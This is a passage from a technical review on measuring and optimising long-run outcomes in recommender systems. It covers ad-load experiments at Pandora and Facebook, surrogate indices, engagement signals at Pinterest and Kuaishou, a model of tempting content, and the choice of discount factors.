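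| Group | Ads per hour | Hours listened | Days active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest ads | 2.7 | 101.8 | 101.7 |
| Control | 3.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Most ads | 5.0 | 97.1 | 97.4 |

One additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening hours by about 0.02% at the start of the experiment and 0.07% by the end. The effect grew for a full year and settled only after 12 to 15 months, so a test of a month or two could have understated the loss by a factor of three. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which listening again took over a year to stabilise.

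Goli and colleagues also broke down the loss in listening hours. Only 18% came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. Another 42% came from active listeners using it on fewer days, and 40% from people who did not listen at all in the final month. A team that measured only hours per active day would have missed more than four-fifths of the loss, even after 21 months.

More ads reduced listening from the beginning, however, so the effect never reversed sign. The experiment also doesn't show that a greedy policy would have lost money. The group with the most ads heard 38% more of them per hour and listened for 3% less time, so it still heard roughly a third more ads in total at the end. If Pandora's reward were the number of ads played, the heaviest load would have been best in both the short run and the long run. Heavier loads also led more people to buy the ad-free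 subscription, at $4.99 a month. Whether heavier loads were more profitable depends on the price of each ad and on how many listeners eventually left for good. Pandora let the researchers publish on condition that they did not discuss what the company should do.

### Two experiments on Facebook

Evidence from Facebook suggests that the harm from ads may be small. Since 2013, Facebook has withheld newsfeed ads from a random 0.5% of its users. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53,083 users in 13 countries in spring 2022, including some who saw ads and some who didn't. They offered each person a random amount between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month. To encourage honest answers, they later paid some of those who accepted and stayed off Facebook.

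Half the users without ads would refuse to give up Facebook for $31.95, compared with $31.04 for users with ads. The difference is not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval runs from $3.06 more without ads to $1.25 more with them. If ads make Facebook less valuable to the median user, they probably reduce its value by less than a tenth.

People with ads did spend 9.4% less time on Facebook. Time spent and the price of giving up Facebook are both long-run measures, but only time spent was clearly lower with ads. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) argue that time spent is probably a poor guide to whether ads help or harm users, because an ad can take someone to another site that they find useful. The price is also an imperfect guide because it depends on survey answers, and Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes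 to a feed seldom change survey measures of satisfaction enough to detect.

A survey of current users also leaves out anyone who left because of ads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this and found that people with ads had, if anything, been on Facebook slightly longer, by 11 days at the median. They describe the no-ads group as people who have never seen an ad in their newsfeed, but some may have seen ads before the experiment began, since it was nine years old and the median membership was more than 11 years.

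A more serious limitation for the question of myopia is that the experiment compares Facebook's normal ads with no ads, and has no group that saw twice the usual number. Facebook also considers how well an ad suits the user when it chooses which ads to show. The result therefore applies to the ads Facebook chose, and a system that maximised today's revenue might choose many more ads or much worse ones. The experiment varied only the ads, so it also can't show whether Facebook's ranking of ordinary posts is myopic.

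The second experiment didn't depend on Facebook's cooperation. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American users who installed a browser extension on their computers. The extension recorded their activity for six weeks, then hid most ads for some of them. Over the next six weeks, hiding 82% of the ads increased time on Facebook by only 6% and the amount of content viewed by 9%. The effect on use stayed small when the researchers kept the extension running for about thirteen more weeks.

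Nineteen weeks is less than half the time Pandora's listeners needed to settle, so a slower response could have come later. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so it would not have changed the ads people saw on their phones. More than half of the participants in every group remained at nineteen weeks, and the dropout rate did not differ between groups.

The Facebook results are similar to Pandora's once both are expressed per 1% cut in ads. An 82% cut in ads raised time spent by 6%, or about 0.07% for each 1%, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues put the figure from the nine-year experiment at 0.094%. Pandora's long-run figure was 0.07%. All three suggest that cutting ads by a tenth would increase use by a little under 1%. Ads do reduce later use, but an effect of this size would rarely be enough on its own to make the greedy choice wrong.

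The quality of the ads may matter more than the number. In another part of the experiment, the extension replaced people's ads with ones that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. The number of ads stayed the same, but people clicked on fewer of them, and in the long run their time on Facebook fell by 13%. A broader index of their activity fell by only 0.03 standard deviations, so the 13% may overstate the change. The result fits Google's finding that bad ads put people off later ones. It also suggests that choosing the most relevant ad is good for both immediate clicks and later use. If so, a myopic policy may be safe for choosing which ad to show, even where it isn't safe for choosing how many.

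### Estimating long-term effects and lifetime value together

Few companies can wait 21 months for each decision. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate two long-run quantities from a short test. Its example is a streaming service that wants to insert an ad between streams. People click on the new ads at first but later stop noticing them, and some get annoyed and leave.

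The *long-term effect* is the difference in clicks per active user once learning has finished. If τ is the effect on a person's first day and $\delta_t$ is how much it has changed after *t* days of exposure, then

$$\text{LTE} = \tau + \lim_{t\to\infty}\delta_t$$

The other quantity is the change in *expected remaining lifetime value*, which adds up clicks over time and includes the people who leave:

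$$\Delta\text{ERLV} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(m_T(t)\,S_T(t) - m_C(t)\,S_C(t)\right)$$

Here *m* is clicks per active user, *S* is the share of users still active, and the subscripts stand for the treatment and control groups.

The method relies on the fact that people enter a test on different days. Those who enter on the same day form a *cohort*, and the estimate proceeds as follows:

1. For each cohort and each length of exposure, subtract the control group's clicks per active user from the treatment group's.
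2. Average the results for each length of exposure across cohorts, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The weights are proportional to one over the variance.
3. Fit the curve $f(t) = \gamma + \alpha e^{-\beta t}$ to these averages. It levels off at γ, which is the long-term effect.
4. For lifetime value, average the clicks and the share of users still active separately for each group, fit a curve to each of the four series, and put the curves into the sum above.

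The second step is the main improvement on earlier methods, which used fewer of the available comparisons. In a 14-day test, eleven cohorts each provide an estimate of the effect after three days of exposure. If only two of these estimates are combined, and their variances are 1 and 4, they get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate then has a variance of 0.8 if their errors are independent.

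Simionato and colleagues tested the method on 14 days of click data from 41,768 users, with artificial treatment effects and departures added. Over 100 simulations, their confidence intervals for learning were half as wide as those from Google's daily-sample method. The average error in lifetime value fell from 0.88 to 0.66. The error in the long-term effect fell only from 0.15 to 0.13, a small gain given how much the errors varied between simulations.

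They then simulated the streaming example, in which ads attract clicks at first but also drive people away. An ordinary analysis of the first week gave an average effect of +0.32, which would have led the company to adopt the ads. The long-term effect was 0.02, so a team that looked only at this number would have thought the ads harmless. But the change in remaining lifetime value was −0.70. The long-term effect did not reflect this loss because it covers only the people who stay, and their clicks had returned to normal. The drop in lifetime value correctly indicates that the ads are harmful, but by itself it would not show whether the company was losing clicks or losing users, which require different remedies.

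The simulations favoured the method in a few ways. Simionato and colleagues added effects that followed an exponential curve and then fitted an exponential curve to them, whereas effects on real users may not follow one. The curve's final level depends most on the longest exposures, for which there is the least data, since only one cohort in a 14-day test reaches 13 days. In a live test, that cohort would also contain a disproportionate number of frequent visitors, because they are the most likely to visit on the first day. The researchers assigned entry days at random, so their simulation doesn't have this bias. LinkedIn's results suggest that the bias matters, since the less active members there were the slowest to change.

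The infinite sum is finite only if the difference between the groups eventually shrinks to zero, for instance because every user leaves. Otherwise the analyst has to stop counting at some point or discount later clicks, and the answer will depend on that choice.

Fourteen days is also much shorter than the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to settle. Sigerson and colleagues argue that a company must run at least a few long experiments to check whether early signals predict long-run outcomes. Checking the predictions of a curve fitted to two weeks of data requires long experiments too.

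## Choosing a long-run objective and early signals for it

A company that can't wait a year for each result has to choose a long-run outcome to aim for and early measurements that can stand in for it. Statisticians call such a measurement a *surrogate*. A good surrogate does not make up for a bad objective. If people renew a subscription mainly because they forget to cancel, even a signal that predicts renewals perfectly will not show whether the service benefits them.

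### Five candidate objectives

The entries below are judgements, and they will vary from one product to another.

| Objective | Delay | Noise | Would the user endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people return | Days to weeks | Data on everyone, but people return for many reasons besides the recommendations | Partly, since habit and notifications also bring people back |
| Subscription renewal | A month to a year | One yes or no per billing period | Mostly, if people renew deliberately; less so if renewal is automatic |
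| Satisfaction in surveys | Seconds to days | Few people answer, and they may not be typical | Yes for the item in question, but not necessarily for the whole evening |
| The user's stated goals | Days to years | Goals differ, and progress is hard to record | Yes, as long as the goals are up to date |
| Later regret | Hours to months | Few answers, which depend on memory | Yes, but it covers only harm |

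The objectives that are easiest to measure tend to be furthest from what the user would endorse. A cooking site can record every day whether a reader has come back, but it has to ask her whether she now cooks more often, which may be why she signed up. Someone who finds a flat stops visiting the property site, so return frequency can even count a success as a failure.

Regret works better as a check on another objective than as the objective itself. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that people who avoid a platform altogether have no regretted use of it. A system could therefore minimise regret by driving everyone away.

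### The surrogate index

Most of these outcomes take too long to observe in an ordinary test. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) gives the example of a streaming service that tests a recommendation algorithm's effect on 90-day retention, with new users joining the test over twelve weeks. At a review in month four, the company knows the 90-day outcome for only about a third of these users, but it knows what all of them did in their first week.

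The *surrogate index* turns early behaviour of this kind into a prediction of the late outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, a paper that first circulated in 2019, combine two sets of data. The experiment records who got the treatment and what each person did early on, but not the long-run outcome. A historical dataset records early behaviour and the long-run outcome for other people, and doesn't have to come from an experiment. The simplest version of the estimate takes three steps:

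1. In the historical data, fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome *Y* from the early signals *S* and from facts about the person, *X*, that predate the treatment.
2. Use the model to calculate a predicted outcome for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

The prediction is the index:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid S=s,\ X=x,\ \text{historical data}\right]$$

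If the model is linear and the experiment is randomised, the estimate is the sum of the treatment's effects on the signals, each multiplied by that signal's coefficient. Suppose a new ranking adds 0.2 saves per person in the first week and removes 0.1 searches. If each save is associated with 3 more percentage points of retention in the historical data and each search with 2, the predicted change is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points. The team doesn't have to decide how many searches a save is worth, because the weights are estimated from the data.

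Athey and colleagues proved that the method gives the true average long-run effect under three assumptions. The first is that the treatment is assigned at random, or as good as random among people with the same *X*. The second, *surrogacy*, is that the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the early signals, so among people with the same *S* and *X*, knowing who got the treatment doesn't help predict *Y*. The third, *comparability*, is that the same early behaviour predicts the same long-run outcome in both datasets.

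Surrogacy can fail even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the signals, if a hidden trait affects both the signals and the outcome. For example, keen cooks save more recipes and stay with a recipe site longer. If a new layout persuades casual visitors to save more recipes, the index will wrongly predict that they will stay as long as keen cooks do. Nobody can detect this failure from the data while the experiment's long-run outcomes are unknown.

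### How a surrogate can rise while the outcome falls

Athey and colleagues warn that if the historical data come from informative advertisements, where clicks predict purchases, an index based on clicks will overrate a clickbait advertisement. This problem matters a great deal for recommenders. An invented example with 90-day retention shows how large the error can be.

| | Old ranking | Clickbait ranking |
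|---|---|---|
| People who click in the first week | 50% | 70% |
| Retention among those who click | 60% | 50% |
| Retention among those who don't | 40% | 40% |
| Retention predicted from clicks | 50% | 54% |
| Actual retention | 50% | 47% |

The index uses the old retention rates, so it predicts 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% for the new ranking, a gain of 4 points. Retention actually falls by 3 points. Surrogacy fails because people who click under the new ranking are less likely to stay than people who click under the old one. Comparability fails too, because the historical data contain no clickbait.

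A second signal can correct the error. Suppose that under the old ranking, two-thirds of those who click read the article. Of these readers, 70% stay, compared with 40% of those who click and leave at once. Under the clickbait ranking, only a third of those who click read the article. An index based on both clicks and reading then predicts 0.7 × (⅓ × 70% + ⅔ × 40%) + 0.3 × 40% = 47%, which is correct. This works only because reading captures everything the clickbait changed. If the new ranking also made readers trust the site less, the prediction would again be too high.

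### How well the index has predicted real outcomes

To test the method, Athey and colleagues used a randomised trial of GAIN, a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s, which has nine years of employment records. They set aside the long-run results from one site, Riverside, and fitted an index to data on 13,725 people at three other sites. The programme had raised Riverside's average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. An index based on the first six quarters put the increase at 6.1 points. If they had assumed that the effect in those six quarters would last, the estimate would have been 11.7 points.

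The nine-year average includes the six quarters that the index used, which made the prediction somewhat easier. The result also depends heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the data are compatible with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4, so we can't tell from them whether the programme helped. Comparability failed a statistical test, although the estimate was still close.

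Because the researchers had the full records, they could also test surrogacy. They predicted the long-run outcome from the early signals, then checked whether knowing who had received the training improved the prediction. Knowing this shifted the prediction by 5.2 points when they used one quarter of signals, but by only 0.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they used six. A company can run the same check on any past experiment it followed to the end. The streaming service could also run it on the third of its users whose 90 days are up, though early joiners may differ from later ones.

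The 95% agreement between early and late decisions at Netflix, mentioned in the previous section, comes from a test of the index in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). The test used 14 days of data on the long-run metric itself to predict the effect on that metric at day 63. Much of the agreement probably comes from tests that had no clear effect either way. The index identified only 65% of the changes that had a significant benefit at day 63. *PROXIMA* (2026), which proposes a way to audit such metrics, reports that the index's launch decisions had a precision of 79%, so about one in five of the launches it recommended would have been mistaken.

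Sigerson and colleagues list situations in which the early version of a metric is likely to predict the later one poorly. These situations include rare purchases (such as travel bookings), new products, and revenue on platforms that can raise it in the short term in ways that reduce engagement.

Netflix has since replaced its main early metric for some tests with a weighted combination of several metrics. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company estimated the total gain from following each metric in 123 past tests, chosen because they resembled the tests it expected to run. It then adopted the combined metric and had computed it for 257 tests by the time the paper was written.

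### Searching for signals at Pinterest

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes how Pinterest chose a few signals from hundreds of candidates. Each signal had to correlate with later visits, be available during or soon after a session, and still predict later visits once the researchers had accounted for the other signals. The researchers took people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks and used their behaviour on a single day to predict who would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% became this active. Given one person who did and one who didn't, the model scored the first higher 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

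Some signals changed direction when the researchers adjusted for how much people had browsed. Before this adjustment, more clicks went with more activity in later weeks. After the researchers divided clicks by the number of images shown and subtracted each person's usual rate, more clicks went with less later activity, as did light engagement with many topics. Saving images and exploring from one image to related ones went with more later activity under both methods. A team using raw clicks as its early signal would have rewarded shallow browsing.

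Pinterest then added rewards for deeper sessions to its ranking model, which raised the number of weekly active users by about 0.1%. It also added a penalty for images that people closed soon after opening, at first within one second. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention was getting worse among less frequent users. For these users, the chance of a save or other further action starts to rise after about half a second, so the penalty probably covered some images that interested them. In a month-long test with a half-second limit for this group, the trends in active users were positive for everyone. *PROXIMA* looks for this kind of failure, in which a signal works on average but misleads for one group of users.

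Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, used a narrower signal at the same company. They trained the ranking model to predict whether a person would save an image and then return to it, either by seeing it again in their collection that day or tapping on it within a week. This links each return to a particular recommendation, although the image may get credit for a visit that would have happened anyway. Chagniot, Vasile and Rohde (2020), in *From Clicks to Conversions*, describe the same weakness in advertising, where companies often credit a sale to the last click before it, even if that click did not cause the sale. Jiang and colleagues found that people who returned to their saved images sooner were active on more days in the following month, but they caution that this may be because active people come back sooner.

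A live test avoids that problem. In one that ran for two months in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group, the new model increased taps on recently saved images by 1.18% per user, total time on the site by 0.39% and active users by 0.10%. This is good evidence that training on the signal brought more people back, at least over two months.

It is much weaker evidence that people benefited. The new model increased saves most for topics such as beauty and entertainment, while saves fell for finance and health. People on Pinterest save many images about health, parenting and crafts but go back to them relatively rarely, perhaps because they are busy doing the exercises or building the shelf. If so, rewarding the model when people return to their saves penalises some of the most useful recommendations.

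### Training on questionnaire answers

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou asks some viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The one-tap question appears at the bottom of the screen after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, with the options satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. Kuaishou shows it on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of viewers respond, so the company gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. To keep billions of clicks from outweighing these answers, the researchers trained a separate part of the ranking model on them and used it to guide the rest.

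They tested the system for seven days in two parts of the app. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time increased by about half a percent in both, while the company's seven-day retention measure rose by only 0.04%. A week is too short to show whether these gains last. Because satisfaction and watch time rose together, the test also doesn't show what the system would do when they conflict.

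To validate the question, the researchers showed that people responded more favourably than usual to the videos they called satisfying. But they also argue that clicks and watch time are unreliable guides to satisfaction. If they are right, agreement with such behaviour is weak evidence that the question measures satisfaction. The question also covers a single video, and people usually answer it while still watching. Someone could truthfully answer "satisfied" for forty videos in a row and later wish she had stopped after ten.

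### Does coming back mean that people benefit?

Kleinberg and colleagues built a model of this problem in which the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest emptied it, when the guest might have preferred the host to take the bowl away.

The model divides the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part, and treats the reflective part's preferences as her real ones. Each item she watches has an average value of $\bar v$ to her and costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she still wants more with probability *q*. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but each one tempts her to watch another with probability *p*. If she visits, the expected number of items she watches, *T*, and her expected net benefit, *S*, are

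$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The second term is the time she spends watching after she has had enough. It makes her visit longer and reduces her benefit. With $\bar v$ = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, she wants five items on average:

| Temptation (*p*) | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
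| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

If *p* rises further, a visit does her more harm than good and she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a platform can vary only *p* and chooses it to maximise the length of visits, the user always ends up with zero benefit.

Over most of this range, retention is no better a guide than the length of a visit. The user's reflective part chooses to visit whenever the expected benefit is positive. She therefore comes back just as reliably for a benefit of 1 as for a benefit of 5, even though she would rather watch half as much, and her retention looks perfect until she deletes the app.

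Long visits can be a bad sign even without temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

The model also supports the opposing view, that lasting use reflects value. Because the reflective part decides whether to visit, nobody in the model keeps returning to a platform that makes them worse off. Retention also becomes more informative when users differ. Suppose a second user has better things to do, with *W* = 1.2. If *p* rises from 0.75 to 0.8, she leaves, while the first user's visits grow from 8 items to 9. The average visit gets longer, but the number of users halves and total viewing falls from 16 items to 9. A platform can therefore learn something about benefit by tracking how many people visit as well as how long they stay. Engagement and benefit can also rise together, up to a point, if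 the more tempting items are more valuable.

This defence of retention depends on people deciding to visit after some reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people come across embedded videos on other sites without ever deciding to open the platform. Push notifications may also bypass that decision, so a visit that starts with one is probably weaker evidence of value than a visit the user starts herself. The model also leaves out habit and addiction, in which past use changes what a person wants. A later section covers this problem.

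Evidence from real users is mixed. In the Facebook survey described earlier, half of the users would have refused about $31 to give up the service for a month. Yet Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media at researchers' request seemed as happy as before or happier. Retention seems most useful for detecting serious harm, and much less useful for choosing between two systems that people keep using.

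To find out which explanation fits its platform, a company could start by surveying people about how long they had wanted to stay and comparing their answers with how long they did stay. In the model, the average gap is *p*/(1 − *p*), which directly measures temptation. The company could also ask how worthwhile each session was. If temptation is strong (*p* greater than *q*), the model predicts that beyond a certain length, longer sessions will leave people worse off.

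To avoid relying on what people say about themselves, the company could run an experiment that suggests a break after a few items, or switches off autoplay, for a random group of users. People who were watching only out of temptation are more likely to leave than those who still want to watch. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more tempting. The company should then keep each group's settings the same for several months and compare how often people return. If users with breaks or no autoplay watch less per visit but return at least as often as the others, the viewing they gave up was probably worth little to them.

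## Choosing how far ahead to optimise

A team that has chosen a long-run objective still has to set the discount factor γ, which controls how much later rewards count in training. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, observe that people working with simulators tend to use the large values common in research on Atari games. Teams with little real data often fall back on a contextual bandit, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. Neither choice is based on how long a recommendation affects a user.

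### What a discount factor means in days

A recommender with γ = 0.4 has an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of only 1.7 recommendations. At γ = 0.9 the horizon is 10. A system that makes one decision a day and uses γ = 59/60 has a horizon of 60 days. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. If every step brings the same reward and γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry 65% of the total weight and later steps carry the rest.

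The same γ can mean very different lengths of time, depending on what counts as a step. Take a user who sees 20 recommendations per session and has 12 sessions in a 30-day month:

| One step is | Horizon at γ = 0.9 | γ needed for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation | Half a session | 0.9979 |
| A session | 25 days | 0.9583 |
| A day | 10 days | 0.9833 |

With γ = 0.9 per recommendation, a reward that arrives 20 recommendations later, in the next session, counts for 12% of its value. A system trained this way gives little weight to whether people come back, though a team could easily think of 0.9 as far-sighted.

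Discounting per session ignores the time between sessions. With a discount factor of 0.9 per session, the next session counts for 90% of its value whether the user returns tomorrow or in a month, so the objective barely penalises a recommendation that keeps the user away for weeks. Discounting by elapsed time corrects this. With a discount factor of 59/60 per day, a visit tomorrow counts for 98% of its value and a visit in 30 days counts for 60%.

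### What a short horizon costs and what it saves

The horizon used in training can differ from the one that matters to the company or its users. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) uses γ_eval for the discount factor that defines success, and γ for the one the program uses to compute a policy. The program computes this policy from an estimated model of how actions change states. Its *planning loss* is how far the policy falls short of the best possible one, with both measured using γ_eval, in the starting state where the shortfall is largest.

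They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and *n* is the number of times each action appears in the data for each state. $\Pi_\gamma$ is the set of policies that are optimal at this γ under at least one pattern of transitions between states. The theorem applies when the rewards are known and only the transitions have to be estimated. A companion theorem covers the case where the rewards are estimated too.

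The first part of the bound covers the loss from short-sightedness and equals the difference between the two effective horizons, multiplied by $R_{\max}$. For a myopic policy with γ_eval = 0.9, that is (10 − 1) × $R_{\max}$, or 9 $R_{\max}$ out of a possible 10 $R_{\max}$. The actual loss can come very close to this. Suppose one action gives a reward of $R_{\max}$ now and nothing afterwards, while another gives slightly less now and $R_{\max}$ at every later step. The myopic policy takes the first and loses almost nine-tenths of the achievable return.

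Most systems are less extreme. In the earlier clickbait example, where a trusting reader is worth 6.0 under sound articles and 2.8 under clickbait, the myopic policy loses 3.2. Planning with γ = 0.6 loses nothing, although the upper bound on its loss is 7.5.

The second part is estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate and grows with γ. Its multiplier, 1/(1 − γ)², rises from 1 at γ = 0 to 100 at γ = 0.9 because mistakes about where an action leads affect every later reward. The set $\Pi_\gamma$ also grows with γ. At γ = 0 it contains a single policy (barring ties), since the transitions don't affect the choice. At high γ it contains a large share of all possible policies, so some will look good in the data by luck. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a flexible model learns the noise in its data.

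Shortening the horizon therefore raises the first part and lowers the second, so a middle value is often best. For example, a system with ten states and two actions has 1,024 possible policies. If we count all of them in $\Pi_\gamma$ for simplicity and set γ_eval = 0.9, the bound at 95% confidence is smallest at an effective horizon of about 2 steps when *n* is 400, 5 steps when *n* is 2,500, and nearly the full 10 when *n* is 10,000. The bound is too loose to use for setting γ, because even its smallest value with 2,500 observations allows a loss of 7.6 $R_{\max}$.

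The same pattern appeared in experiments with much less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and estimated a model of each from between 5 and 50 sequences of ten random actions. They evaluated the resulting policies using γ_eval = 0.99. In a typical problem, the loss fell as the γ used for planning increased, then rose again. The best γ increased with the amount of data, but even with 50 sequences it averaged well below 0.99.

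They suggest using cross-validation to choose γ in practice. The team splits the data into three parts, computes a policy for each candidate γ from two of them, and values that policy in a model estimated from the third. It repeats this with each part held out in turn and picks the γ with the best average value. The team must value every policy with γ_eval, because scoring each policy with its own γ would compare totals over different lengths of time. In the experiments, this procedure did nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every amount of data. However, a model estimated from a small held-out part can misjudge long-run values and may make a myopic policy look better than it is.

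The cost of short sight is also smaller when actions have little influence on the next state. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, studied this for accurate models. Let *d* be the most that the choice of action can change the probability of reaching any group of states, and let κ be the largest difference in value between two states under the short-horizon policy. The loss is then at most

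$$\frac{d\,\kappa\,(\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma)}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})\,(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}(1-d))}$$

If *d* is zero, a short horizon costs nothing, as with the airport screen described earlier. For a small *d*, return to the clickbait example and suppose that only one clickbait article in a hundred disillusions a reader. Then *d* = 0.01 and κ = 0.8, and with γ_eval = 0.9 the myopic policy can lose at most 0.66, compared with 9 under the general bound. (It actually loses nothing, because lasting harm is rarer than one in nine.)

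### Blackwell optimality

In the original clickbait example, sound articles are best at every γ above 0.5, so planning with 0.6 gives the same policy as planning with 0.999. More generally, David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every system with finitely many states and actions has a policy that stays optimal for all values of γ close enough to 1. Researchers call this policy *Blackwell-optimal*.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the *Blackwell discount factor* as the threshold above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. This threshold exists because each policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ, so two different return curves can cross only finitely many times. The number of policies is also finite, so there is a last crossing, after which the ranking of policies never changes.

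If a team knew this threshold, it could use any γ above it without working out the exact horizon. Trying a few values of γ will not reliably find the threshold, because the best policy can switch back and forth as γ increases. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, one option gives a reward of 1 immediately. Another gives nothing now, 6 at the next step and −8 at the one after, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ². The first option is better when γ is below 0.25 or above 0.5, and the second is better between those values. A team that tried only 0.2 and 0.6 would get the same answer twice and miss the change in between. Grand-Clément and Petrik also proved that in systems with more states, the best policy can switch any number of times, at any chosen values of γ.

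Mathematicians can calculate a γ that is certain to be high enough, but it may be too high to be useful. In the clickbait example, the effective horizon actually needed is 2 steps, but Grand-Clément and Petrik's formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁷. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) provides a formula that reduces this to 61.

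Allamigeon and colleagues proved that the horizon a system needs can grow exponentially with its number of states. With ten states, rewards no larger than 1, and transition probabilities that are multiples of one tenth, it can exceed a billion steps. This is a deliberately constructed worst case, and there is no evidence that recommenders resemble it.

Both formulas also require the exact rewards and transition probabilities, but a recommender has only estimates. Boone and Tuynman (2025) point out in *Towards Blackwell Optimality* that a slight change in the model can make the threshold jump. Suppose one feed earns 3 extra clicks at the start, and another earns θ more clicks per day forever. The second is better once the horizon exceeds 3/θ days, which is 300 days if θ is 0.01 and 3,000 if it is 0.001. If θ is exactly zero, the first feed is better at every horizon. Boone and Tuynman proved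 that a learning algorithm can become ever more likely to recommend a Blackwell-optimal policy as data accumulate. In some systems, though, it can never certify that it has found one, because no amount of data can establish that θ is exactly zero.

A platform also has many kinds of user, who may need different horizons. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns language models, notes that for any finite set of problems of finite length, some γ below 1 exceeds every problem's threshold and so is high enough for all of them. For a recommender, the users who react most slowly would therefore determine the horizon for everyone. Lefebvre and Durand similarly point out that a handful of states can push the threshold very high.

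### When the system cannot see the user's state

Recommenders rarely observe trust or fatigue directly. Lefebvre and Durand argue that missing information like this favours shorter horizons. They generated 10,000 random ten-state problems and hid information by merging states into fewer observations. The fewer observations the program had, the lower the Blackwell discount factor tended to be, and with only one observation the myopic policy was optimal. They also trained a program to balance a pole on a moving cart. The longest horizon worked best with accurate sensors, but a shorter one could do better when the sensors were moderately noisy.

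The result for merged states comes from a simplified model, which assumes that the hidden states behind an observation are equally likely, whatever the policy has done before. Merging trusting and disillusioned readers in the clickbait example gives clickbait an average reward of 0.6 and a sound article 0.4. With only one observation, the model contains no later harm, so clickbait is optimal at every γ. Yet a trusting reader is still worth more than twice as much under a policy of always showing sound articles as under one of always showing clickbait. Merging the states hides the harm from the planner without reducing it, so a low threshold in a crude model is weak evidence that a myopic policy is safe.

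### How much lookahead do games need?

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) defines "effective horizon" not as 1/(1 − γ) but as roughly the number of steps ahead a program must search exhaustively before random play is enough to identify the best action. The researchers studied 155 environments from common benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection and 33 MiniGrid puzzles. For each one, they worked out every state and its transitions, up to tens of millions of states.

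In its simplest form, their algorithm tries each action many times, playing at random to the end of the game each time, and takes the action with the highest average total reward. This makes it greedy on the Q-function of a random policy. With exact averages, this rule was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. Of the 95 that PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, could solve, it was optimal in 80, and nearly all the others needed only a few steps of exhaustive search before the random play.

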